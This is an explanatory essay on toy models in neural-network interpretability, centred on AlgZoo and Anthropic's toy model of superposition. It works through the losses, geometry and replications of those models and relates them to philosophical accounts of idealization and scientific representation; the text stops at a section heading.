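# Toy Models in Interpretability and the Philosophy of Idealization and Modeling

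## What a toy model is in interpretability, and what it is asked to show

A toy model is a very simple, highly idealized model of some phenomenon. Physicists, ecologists and economists have long used toy models, and in recent years researchers have built many in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks work inside. These are mostly small neural networks, some with fewer than a hundred adjustable numbers, which people can analyse far more thoroughly than the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers build them partly to learn about the large models. This raises the question of what people can learn about a subject from a model they know to be false of it, which philosophers of science have asked about other fields for decades.

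### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many small steps. Each step happens in a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Designers typically fix features such as the number of layers, the neurons in each layer, their connections and the learning procedure in advance (Kästner and Crook, 2024, *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*). The weights come from training, in which an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors. Nobody specifies how the finished network should do its task, so researchers have to discover its inner organization.

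*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a network small enough to follow by hand. It receives two numbers in turn, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the smaller one. It has two neurons, A and B, and ten weights. In a version whose weights ARC's researchers set by hand, the first number gives A an activation of max(0, x₀) and B an activation of max(0, −x₀). When the second number arrives, each neuron combines it with both earlier activations, so that A becomes max(0, x₁ − x₀) and B becomes max(0, x₀ − x₁). The score is A − B for the first position and B − A for the second. With the inputs 3 and 5, A ends at 2 and B at 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

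A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Here, A's final activation represents how far the second number exceeds the first. In larger networks, a feature often does not correspond to any single neuron, and researchers commonly look for it as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons.

Ablation means removing part of a network, often by setting its activation to zero, to see what changes. Setting A to zero at the last step makes the inputs 3 and 5 produce a tie, while 5 and 3 still produce the right answer. So A matters only when the second number is larger. In the university lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) distinguishes this general kind of causal evidence from evidence from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain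 the information, but the network may not be using it.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. ARC found a two-neuron circuit in a larger AlgZoo network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, whose task is to find the second-largest of ten numbers. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen before the newest one. The other holds roughly the amount, if any, by which the newest number exceeds that maximum.

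Large language models are transformers, a kind of network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Besides ordinary neurons, a transformer contains attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current position. Researchers understand a few kinds of head quite well. One is the induction head, which continues repetitions. If "Lovelace" followed "Ada" earlier in a text, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

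### Three things called toy models

Interpretability researchers use the phrase "toy model" for three rather different objects.

Some toy models are networks trained on synthetic data to isolate a single phenomenon. The best known is the toy model of superposition. Researchers at Anthropic generated its inputs from a known list of features and gave the network too few dimensions to represent each feature separately. They can check any claim about what the network represents against that list, whereas nobody has such a list for English prose.

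Other toy models are small networks trained on an algorithmic task. The standard task is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. The AlgZoo networks are also of this kind. Researchers know the right answer for every input and can usually write down a correct algorithm, but the network may have learned a different algorithm or a rough approximation to one. They study the network to find out which it learned.

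Another kind of toy model is a very small language model that predicts real text or code. The usual example is GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 124 million weights, and some researchers train transformers with only one or two layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model down to the part responsible for a given hand-crafted task. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts. The advantage of these models is their small size, near the bottom of the range of millions to trillions of parameters that Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* (2026) gives for neural networks. But researchers have neither a list of the models' true features nor a correct algorithm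 for the whole prediction task.

Researchers can inspect every weight in the smallest networks, and ARC's researchers used the weights of the trained ten-weight network to derive its error rate. Unlike the hand-built version, the trained network makes a mistake on about 1 input pair in 13,000. The researchers divided the plane of possible input pairs into six regions and worked out the network's output in each. In two of the regions, a perfect network would weight the two inputs equally, but the trained one does so only to within about one part in 2¹¹. It therefore gives wrong answers in a thin slice of the plane covering about 1 part in 2π × 2¹¹ of all cases, which is close to the error rate they measured.

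Such networks also take little enough compute to train that researchers can repeat the training. A network's solution may depend on its random starting weights, so a researcher who has found a mechanism will want to know whether it also appears in networks trained from different starts. ARC supplies five more versions of its 432-weight network, each from a different random start, and holds that a good method should work on those too. Few people could afford to run the same check on a frontier model, one of the most capable language models of its time.

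A small network can still be hard to understand, though. When ARC released AlgZoo, its researchers believed they more or less understood a network with 32 weights, but they had failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

### Model and target

Philosophers distinguish a model from its target, the system or general phenomenon that people use it to learn about. In interpretability the target is usually a large language model, or something that happens in many of them. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as strongly idealized, extremely simple models that refer to a target phenomenon.

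Idealization, in their usage, includes both Aristotelian idealization, which leaves things out, and Galilean idealization, which deliberately distorts them. A model of a pendulum is Aristotelian when it leaves out the pendulum's colour, and a model is Galilean when an economist assumes perfectly rational agents or a physicist lets the number of molecules in a gas go to infinity. The toy model of superposition idealizes in both ways. It leaves out attention heads and language, and in its basic form the features occur independently of one another, unlike the features of real text.

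A model is simpler the fewer explanatory factors it represents. One of their main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves whenever fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few steps, the colours have separated into blocks. The model leaves out income, education and nearly everything else about a real city.

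The third mark fits some toy networks badly. A network that does modular addition becomes a model of other networks only when somebody uses it to draw conclusions about them, and that person should then say which networks and which conclusions. Some toy systems may not need a target at all. Luczak (2017), in *Talk about toy models*, uses the Kac ring, a simple system in statistical mechanics, to argue that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything. AlgZoo seems to be an example, since ARC offers its networks mainly as test cases for methods.

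Very small language models also fit the definition poorly. GPT-2 Small has 124 million weights and predicts real text, so it is neither extremely simple nor very idealized. It resembles a small member of the target class more than a caricature of it. Reutlinger and colleagues allow for borderline cases because they regard simplicity and idealization as matters of degree. They also restrict their account to mathematical models and set aside material ones, such as the simple model organisms of biology, which may be the better comparison for a small trained network.

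They acknowledge that because their definition makes a toy model literally false of its target, a sceptic may ask why anyone should take it for more than "mathematized science fiction". They reply in part that some toy models belong to a well-confirmed theory, as a model of the Sun and a single planet belongs to Newton's mechanics. Toy networks belong to no comparably well-confirmed theory, so their makers have to justify trusting them some other way.

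### The dispute over small settings

In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind complains that many people write very detailed research proposals around toy models without including a step to check that real language models do the same thing. He calls this a crucial mistake, because "real models are messy and ugly and cursed". Nanda has studied small systems himself. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he discussed his work on induction heads and on grokking, the late and sudden jump from memorizing to generalizing that small networks can make on tasks such as modular addition.

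Nanda's position had hardened by December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported that the DeepMind team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of projects with measurable benefits. The post leaves toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to start. The team thinks both are so artificial and so far from frontier models that a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalize. It still expects some excellent toy projects, but wants each to have a convincing final goal and an objective test of progress towards it. It also counts superposition among the topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, which is a considerable concession because so much of the work on superposition has used toy models. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability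 research*, argues more mildly that researchers should analyse problems that matter, and should not choose only toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the method to something important.

In *AlgZoo*, Jacob Hilton of ARC argues that the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones. People probably can't fully understand a model with billions of parameters until they can easily understand one with a few hundred. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes a standard for progress. Anyone can estimate how well a network performs by running it on random inputs. Someone who understands the network should be able to calculate its performance from the weights, without samples, at least as accurately for the same amount of computing. ARC easily beat sampling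 on a ten-weight network and roughly matched it on a 32-weight one. It would regard matching sampling on a 432-weight network as a major breakthrough.

Leo Gao, whose sparse models were described above, also holds to the larger goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he responds to the pragmatic turn by arguing that the field has made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* is more cautious about the same research, acknowledging a "long path" between this work and a full understanding of the company's most powerful models.

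Nanda and Hilton disagree less directly than it first appears. Nanda doubts that findings carry over from small networks to large ones. Hilton doesn't assume that they do, but argues that a method that cannot cope with 432 weights is unlikely to give a complete account of a network with billions. This seems right, but it matters only to people who want a complete account, and Nanda's team no longer seeks one. We also can't conclude from it how a language model finds the second-largest number in a list. ARC points out that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, but they may do them quite differently from the small networks.

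### Four claims that a toy result might support

Much of the trouble comes from running together claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim a toy model can support is that something can happen, and one clear instance is enough to show it. Schelling took his model to show that segregation can arise among people without strongly racist attitudes, and his grid supports that claim without any data from real cities. Similarly, a toy network in which training produces superposition shows that training can produce it. The claim that this can happen in a language model is slightly stronger, because it requires that a language model could meet the same conditions as the toy.

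A claim that something does happen in large models has to be checked in those models. Researchers can use the toy result to decide what to look for. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of superposition, part of a project that grades interpretability claims, grades claims about toy models and real models separately. It accepts the claim about structure for toy models, where the weights support it, and leaves the claims about real models at the grade "Proposed".

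A claim about how something happens in a language model is even harder to support with a toy model, because two networks can do the same task in different ways. ARC's researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand for the ten-number task, and it gets 99% of cases right. The trained network, which has 16 neurons and 432 weights, gets 95.3%. The researchers fully understood the network they had built, but they still could not match most of the trained network's neurons to anything in it. Since a known solution can fail to explain even a network this small on the same task, a mechanism found in a toy model is at best a hypothesis about a language model. Testing it requires interventions, such as ablation, on the language model itself.

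Toy results give the least support to the claim that something is absent from large models. A transformer with one attention layer does not form induction heads, because the usual mechanism needs a head in one layer to feed a head in a later one. Transformers with two layers do form them, so it would be wrong to conclude from the one-layer case that language models lack induction heads. A researcher who argues for absence therefore needs a reason to think that whatever prevents the phenomenon in the small network also prevents it in the large one.

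## The toy model of superposition and what its authors inferred from it

A neural network exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap slightly. Superposition could explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, they knew of no work that had unambiguously shown superposition in a neural network. They built networks simple enough to show it and considered which of their findings were likely to hold in large models.

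### The network and its data

The main network is trained to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then restore the original list. Each number in the list is the value of one feature. Elhage and colleagues think of the list as the activations of an imaginary larger network with one neuron per feature, so the toy network has to store the activations of n neurons in m dimensions.

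If x is the list of feature values, the network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the m hidden dimensions. The hidden activation h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The network reads the features back by multiplying h by Wᵀ, the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, which measures how far h points along each feature's direction. It then adds a bias b, one constant per feature, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

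Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the following sum averaged over many inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how heavily an error on feature i counts. Since the researchers generate the inputs themselves, they have to decide what features are like. The basic set-up makes seven assumptions about them:

1. The researchers know the features in advance.
2. There are more features than hidden dimensions.
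3. Features are sparse. Each one is zero with probability S and active with probability p = 1 − S, and S is usually the same for all of them.
4. An active feature takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no feature is ever negative.
5. Features are independent, so whether one is active makes no difference to the others.
6. Features are unequal in importance. In one typical run, each counts 0.7 times as much as the one before it.
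7. Each feature has a single direction, and the directions of active features simply add up.

Elhage and colleagues argue that assumptions 2, 3 and 6 are realistic. Most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King, for example, and language models contain information about little-known people, presumably more people than the models have neurons. The researchers admit that the even spread of values in assumption 4 is arbitrary. Several of their experiments drop one of the assumptions, for instance by making all features equally important or making some occur together.

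With 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, which features the network stores depends on sparsity. When all the features are always active, the network stores the five most important in a dimension each and does not store the other 15. A network without the ReLU does this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network stores extra features in overlapping directions as features become active less often. The less important features overlap first, and at high sparsity all the features do. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the network stores two features when all five are always active. It stores four at 80% sparsity, as two pairs of opposite directions, and all five at 90%, as a pentagon.

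### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, shows why this happens. Each feature is active with probability p.

One option is to store the features as opposites, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network's two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, with a value of 0.8, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, both correct, because the ReLU changes the second output from −0.8 to 0. Errors arise only when both features are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.3. In general, both errors equal the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its average square is 1/6. The two squared errors therefore add up to 1/3 on average, and both features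 are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

The other option is to keep one feature and drop the other, with W = [1, 0]. The network reconstructs the first feature perfectly. For the second, the best constant output is the average value, p/2, which the bias can supply. The expected loss is the variance of the second feature, which is its average square (p/3) minus the square of its average (p²/4). *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) gives a general formula for the loss from an unrepresented feature, and it reduces to the same p/3 − p²/4 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

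Storing the features as opposites gives a lower loss than keeping one feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 with superposition and 0.0308 with one feature, about nine times as much. Keeping one feature is better at p = 0.9, where its loss is 0.0975, compared with 0.27 for superposition.

The ReLU is essential to this result. Without it, an active feature would disturb the other's output even when the other was inactive. Storing the features as opposites would then give a loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4) even with the best biases, twice the loss from leaving one out, however rare the features were.

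The threshold of 4/7 depends on details of the set-up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which an active feature always has the value 1 and the network outputs zero for a feature it has dropped. The loss is then 2p² from superposition and p from dropping a feature, so the threshold is 1/2. If the network outputs the dropped feature's average value instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. In all these versions, the loss from superposition shrinks with p² while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only with p, so superposition gives the lower loss once features are rare enough.

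Elhage and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger networks by splitting the loss according to how many features are active at once. When features are very sparse, most of the loss that matters comes from inputs with one active feature. On such inputs, representing the active feature well lowers the loss, and interference raises it. Interference is the error that arises when an active feature partly activates others whose directions overlap with its own. If it pushes another feature's output below zero, it adds no loss, because the ReLU sets that output to zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the outputs of active features, so the weights have to grow to compensate.

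### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues next varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10, with the first fixed at 1. They also varied how often each feature was active, from always down to 1% of the time. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They recorded whether the network had left out the second feature, stored it in superposition or given it the whole dimension. The resulting map has three regions, and they call it a phase diagram by analogy with the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

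They also drew a theoretical version by calculating the losses of three fixed layouts, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and marking which was lowest at each point. Its boundaries follow from the arithmetic above. If the second feature has importance I, storing the two as opposites gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, and dropping the second gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). For I up to 1, superposition therefore has the lowest loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). With I = 1 this threshold is 4/7 again, and with I = 0.1 it is 0.16, so a feature that matters little gets a share of the dimension only if both features are fairly rare. With I = 10 the threshold is also 0.16, but above it the network drops the first feature and gives the second the whole dimension.

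At a boundary, the loss curves of two layouts cross and the best layout changes abruptly. In the theoretical version, Elhage and colleagues confirmed that this is a first-order phase change, meaning that the slope of the lowest achievable loss jumps at the crossing. They take this as grounds for hope, because a sharp boundary would mean that superposition can be absent altogether, not merely reduced. However, the calculation compares only the layouts that somebody thought to include. Shi and colleagues also point out that the trained version shows the solutions training reached, which may not be the best.

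### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

To study how larger sets of features share space, the researchers trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They expected the number of dimensions per stored feature to fall smoothly as sparsity increased. Instead it stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity. To find out why, they defined a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

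Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of feature i's direction, which is near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the sum of the squared overlaps between Ŵᵢ, which is the same direction scaled to length 1, and every feature's direction, including feature i's own. A feature that overlaps with no other has D = 1. In a pair of opposites, each feature overlaps fully with itself and its partner, so D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, each direction is 120° from the other two and its overlap with each is −1/2, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

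| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions shared | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dimension | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

When the researchers plotted D for every feature, the values clustered at these fractions. The 30 dimensions had split into small groups at right angles to one another, each containing a few regularly arranged features, so features in different groups didn't interfere. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out on a sphere. This is because, if every stored feature has a direction of length 1 and there are no biases, reducing interference amounts to spreading points over a sphere under a slightly unusual rule of repulsion.

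The values of D also add up to roughly the number of hidden dimensions when the features are packed efficiently. In a comment on the web version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Fred Zhang of UC Berkeley traces this to a known result about matrices. Shi and colleagues show that D is the "feature capacity" that Redwood Research defined in a related toy model, and that its values never add up to more than the number of hidden dimensions.

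The shapes distort when the features are not uniform. If one feature in a pentagon of five becomes rarer, its neighbours move towards it. When it is about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the pentagon collapses into two pairs of opposites and the network drops the rare feature. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room and side by side if there isn't, and under enough pressure the network merges them into one direction. Features that never occur together tend to become opposites, which keeps the loss lowest because the two never interfere.

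The researchers also watched the shapes form during training. The loss dropped suddenly when individual features jumped from one value of D to another. This led them to suspect that the smooth improvement of large models during training consists of many such small jumps.

Another experiment measured the toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network fail. When features have overlapping directions, an attacker can make small changes to many features that add up to a large error in a more important one. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

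### Computing absolute values with too few neurons

The network described so far only stores features, and its hidden layer has no neurons in the usual sense. Since no ReLU acts on h, rotating all the hidden directions together wouldn't change the output, so the individual hidden dimensions have no special meaning. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues had to add a ReLU to the hidden layer. They also gave the network something to compute, because a hidden ReLU doesn't help a network that only copies its input, and training tends to produce weights that bypass it.

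The task was to output the absolute value of every feature. Active features now ranged from −1 to 1, and the network had separate weights for reading and writing:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this method. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features this way. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the 20 most important features carried almost 99% of the total importance.

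When features were always active, or active 30% of the time, each neuron represented one feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance, while the neurons for the most important features each still had only one. At 0.1%, all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons in the intermediate range had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations indicated a single feature and their weaker ones a mixture. Researchers had already described neurons like this in language models.

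The researchers worked out most of what the polysemantic neurons in one network were doing. Suppose a neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, and writes to A's output with weight 1/2 and to B's with weight 2. If A is 0 and B is −1, the neuron's activation is 1/2, so it contributes the correct value of 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. If A is 1 and B is 0, the activation is 2, so it contributes the correct value of 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be 0. A second neuron cancels this error by strongly suppressing B's output whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The uneven weights concentrate the interference on one output, where another neuron can cancel it.

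Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can compute on features in superposition as well as store them. They could not measure how much extra computation this makes possible, because changing the sparsity changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable. They also left open whether the absolute value is typical of what networks compute.

Later researchers have disagreed about how far the question is settled. Shi and colleagues accept the experiment as a small trained example of computation in superposition. However, according to *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), until very recently no toy model had developed such computation through training instead of design. The paper studies a different network, which has 50 neurons and is trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. An early version achieved a surprisingly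 low loss, which looked like evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Shi and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared when another team removed an unintended mixing of the features from the task. After this fix, a network trained on squared error computed half the features properly and dropped the rest. A network spread its errors over all 100 features only when the loss raised errors to a higher power, such as the fourth. The absolute-value experiment is therefore a clear example under its own conditions, but weak evidence that networks generally learn to compute this way.

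### Replications and an extra regime

Elhage and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment, and published several independent replications with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the basic results, the phase diagrams and the first geometry plot, and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced some of the basic plots, the clustering of D and the jumps during training "with very little fuss". They and the other early replicators wrote their own code from a description in a draft, so a programming error at Anthropic is unlikely to explain the results. Elhage and colleagues later added replications by Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn. Two of the original authors also reported that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts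 longer.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, leaving out the biases. His solution covers every possible pair of weights, whereas the theoretical phase diagram covered only three. He found a regime that the original authors had missed, in which both features have a weight of about 1/√2. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime, because the hidden dimension holds only the sum of the two features and the network can't tell them apart. It occurs when features are common and both are important.

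The losses from the worked example explain why. With both weights at 1/√2, each output is (x₁ + x₂)/2, the average of the two features, and the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. Dropping one feature gives the same loss when a bias can supply its average value. Without a bias, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, and opposites give p²/3. At p = 0.9, those losses are 0.3 and 0.27, while the averaging layout, which nobody had considered, has a loss of only 0.0975. The authors' list of plausible solutions was therefore incomplete even for a network with two weights. Comparing only their original three layouts would suggest that superposition is always best in the bias-free network, because p²/3 is less than p/3 at every p below 1. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes shift smoothly between layouts, which accounts for a blurred area in the trained phase diagram where the three regions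 meet.

In a more recent reproduction, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained networks with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension and superposition served no purpose. At 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features still appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training examples, so the network takes longer to learn them, and someone who stops training too early can mistake an unfinished network for one that uses superposition.

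Bal also reports a new regime of "diffuse sharing" among 160 features in 20 dimensions, where each feature has a D of only about 0.08 although the network clearly represents it. But Bal's formula for D omits the step that scales Wᵢ to length 1. Restoring that step multiplies each value by the squared length of Wᵢ, here about 1.4, and gives roughly 0.11. Since D can't average more than 20/160, or 0.125, in such a network, this looks like ordinary superposition with about eight features per dimension. When the features are always active, the same omission leads Bal to class all 160 as having a dedicated dimension each, which is impossible with 20 dimensions.

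### What the authors expected to generalize

Elhage and colleagues are confident that superposition occurs in their own networks. They are much more careful about other networks, and write near the start of their paper that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They hypothesize that the networks people use in practice are noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones.

Towards the end of "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage et al. discuss which of their results are likely to generalize. Their intuition is that superposition itself likely will, as will the division of neurons into polysemantic ones and ones that respond to a single feature, and perhaps the link to adversarial examples. They are much less certain about the geometry and the learning dynamics. They say the structure of pentagons and tetrahedra seems almost too elegant to be true and is probably at least partly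 a quirk of the toy model.

The main reason "Toy Models of Superposition" gives for trusting its model is that the model fits what researchers had already observed about polysemantic neurons. These neurons exist in many networks, often in the same layer as neurons with a single clear meaning. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they are more common in later layers. In transformer language models, neurons in the first layer after attention are often extremely polysemantic.

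This is weaker support than it may seem. The first two observations are much of what led researchers to propose superposition, so a model built to produce superposition had to match them to be credible. The other two are closer to a test, because the toy model predicts that rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons. But to apply this prediction, Elhage and colleagues have to assume that features are rarer where polysemantic neurons are common. They argue that a dog's floppy ear appears in fewer images than a simple edge does, and that early neurons in a language model may have to distinguish the English word "die" from the German one. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody had measured how rare these networks' features were, and the authors list that measurement among their open questions.

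Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles in two neurons. If the directions are turned by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, although the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. They also describe research on networks with enough neurons for every feature, in which random starting weights placed several features on the same neuron and training left them there. To establish superposition in a real network, researchers would have to show that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions, and they can't show that by counting polysemantic neurons.

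## What the superposition model represents

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on random numbers, and an engineer could use one of these networks to compress sensor readings. Like any toy network, it represents language models only when people use it to represent them.

In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg distinguish what makes something represent a target at all from what makes it do so accurately. They imagine a shipbuilder who doesn't know a ship's shape and uses an empty barrel as a model of it. The barrel represents the ship, though badly. So anyone who claims that the superposition model is wrong about its target must first say what the target is.

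### Four possible targets

The target might be a single language model, such as GPT-2 Small. Researchers could then show by measurement that the toy model misrepresents GPT-2 Small, for example by finding that the language model's features often occur together.

The target might instead be language models in general. Nguyen and Frigg allow a model to represent a type, as when a physicist uses one model to represent hydrogen atoms in general. A single exception would refute a claim about all language models, but not a claim about what is typical of them. Whoever uses the superposition model this way also has to say which language models belong to the type.

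A third candidate is polysemantic neurons, which the superposition hypothesis is meant to explain. The basic toy network can't represent neurons accurately or inaccurately, because its hidden layer has none in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues offer it as an analogue of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and of the residual stream, the running list of activations that a transformer's layers read from and add to. Only the versions with a hidden ReLU can represent neurons. If polysemantic neurons in language models mostly came from accidents of random starting weights, those versions would misrepresent the cause of polysemanticity, even if the residual stream contained a lot of superposition.

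The last candidate is an imagined larger network without interference. Elhage and colleagues describe the toy's input as the activations of such a network, and they have in mind a definition of a feature in terms of neurons in sufficiently large models. But nobody has built such a network, and Nguyen and Frigg hold that a model can denote (refer to) only what exists. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, they distinguish portraying something from representing it. James Clerk Maxwell's ether model portrays the ether but doesn't represent it, because the ether doesn't exist. The toy's input can likewise portray a larger network without denoting one, in which case it can't misrepresent one either. The claim that a language model behaves as if it were compressing a larger network is about the language model rather than the larger network.

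The most useful target is therefore a layer of activations in transformer language models in general, since such layers exist and most of the conclusions people want to draw are about them. But nobody fitted the superposition model to a language model, so its construction doesn't settle what its target is. By contrast, Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses simple rule lists that have a particular system as their target from the start, because developers build them to approximate an opaque system's decisions.

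### Similarity

Resemblance alone isn't enough for a model to represent its target. Resemblance runs both ways, so if it were enough, a language model would represent the toy model, which it doesn't. Misrepresentation would also be impossible, because a model that didn't resemble its target wouldn't represent it at all. The philosopher Ronald Giere avoids the second problem by giving a role to the user, who proposes, possibly falsely, that the model resembles the target in certain respects and for a certain purpose.

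Michael Weisberg adds a way to measure the resemblance, adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In simplified form, it is

similarity = shared / (shared + only in the model + only in the target)

where each term is the total weight of the properties in that group, and the weights depend on the user's purpose. Here is a short comparison of the toy with a language model:

| Property | Toy network | Language model |
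|---|---|---|
| Rare features | Yes | Yes |
| Features of unequal importance | Yes | Yes |
| Weights found by training | Yes | Yes |
| More represented features than dimensions | Yes | Yes, if superposition occurs |
| Features independent of one another | Yes | No |
| Feature values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| Task is to copy the input | Yes | No |
| Attention heads | No | Yes |
| Many layers | No | Yes |
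| Task is to predict text | No | Yes |

With equal weights, the similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. A user asking why superposition arises might weight the first four properties three times as heavily as the others, which raises the similarity to 12/18, or 0.67. A user asking which features end up in opposite directions might weight independence five times as heavily as any other property, which lowers the similarity to 4/14, or 0.29.

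This makes disagreements explicit but can't settle the main one. The fourth property counts as shared only if language models use superposition, which is what people hope to learn from the toy model. If language models don't use it, the value falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

Another difficulty is that properties can be similar without being the same. A feature in the toy model may be active 1% of the time, and a feature in a language model 0.1% of the time. Wendy Parker suggests treating such quantities as sharing an imprecise property, such as lying within a certain range, and Weisberg accepts that his account needs this. Nguyen and Frigg doubt that it works for properties without numerical values.

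Scoring properties one at a time also assumes that each contributes independently of the others. *Models Don’t Decompose That Way* argues that our best scientific models typically don't meet the assumptions this requires. The superposition model is a good example, because its use of opposite pairs depends on the simplifying assumption that features are never negative. If two features share a dimension as opposites, the hidden activation is x₁ − x₂. If negative values were possible, a first feature at −0.8 would give the same activation as a second feature at 0.8, and the network couldn't tell them apart.

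Nguyen and Frigg's own main objection to similarity accounts is that people often learn from a model by using its differences from the target. A shipbuilder has to tow a 1:100 model of a ship at a tenth of the ship's speed to produce the same pattern of waves. The shipbuilder then has to multiply the model's wave resistance by about a million, the ratio of the volumes of water the ship and the model displace. A defender of similarity can reply that the model and the ship still share a shape and a wave pattern. Nguyen and Frigg accept this, but answer that it doesn't describe how the shipbuilder gets from the model's resistance to the ship's.

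### The DEKI account

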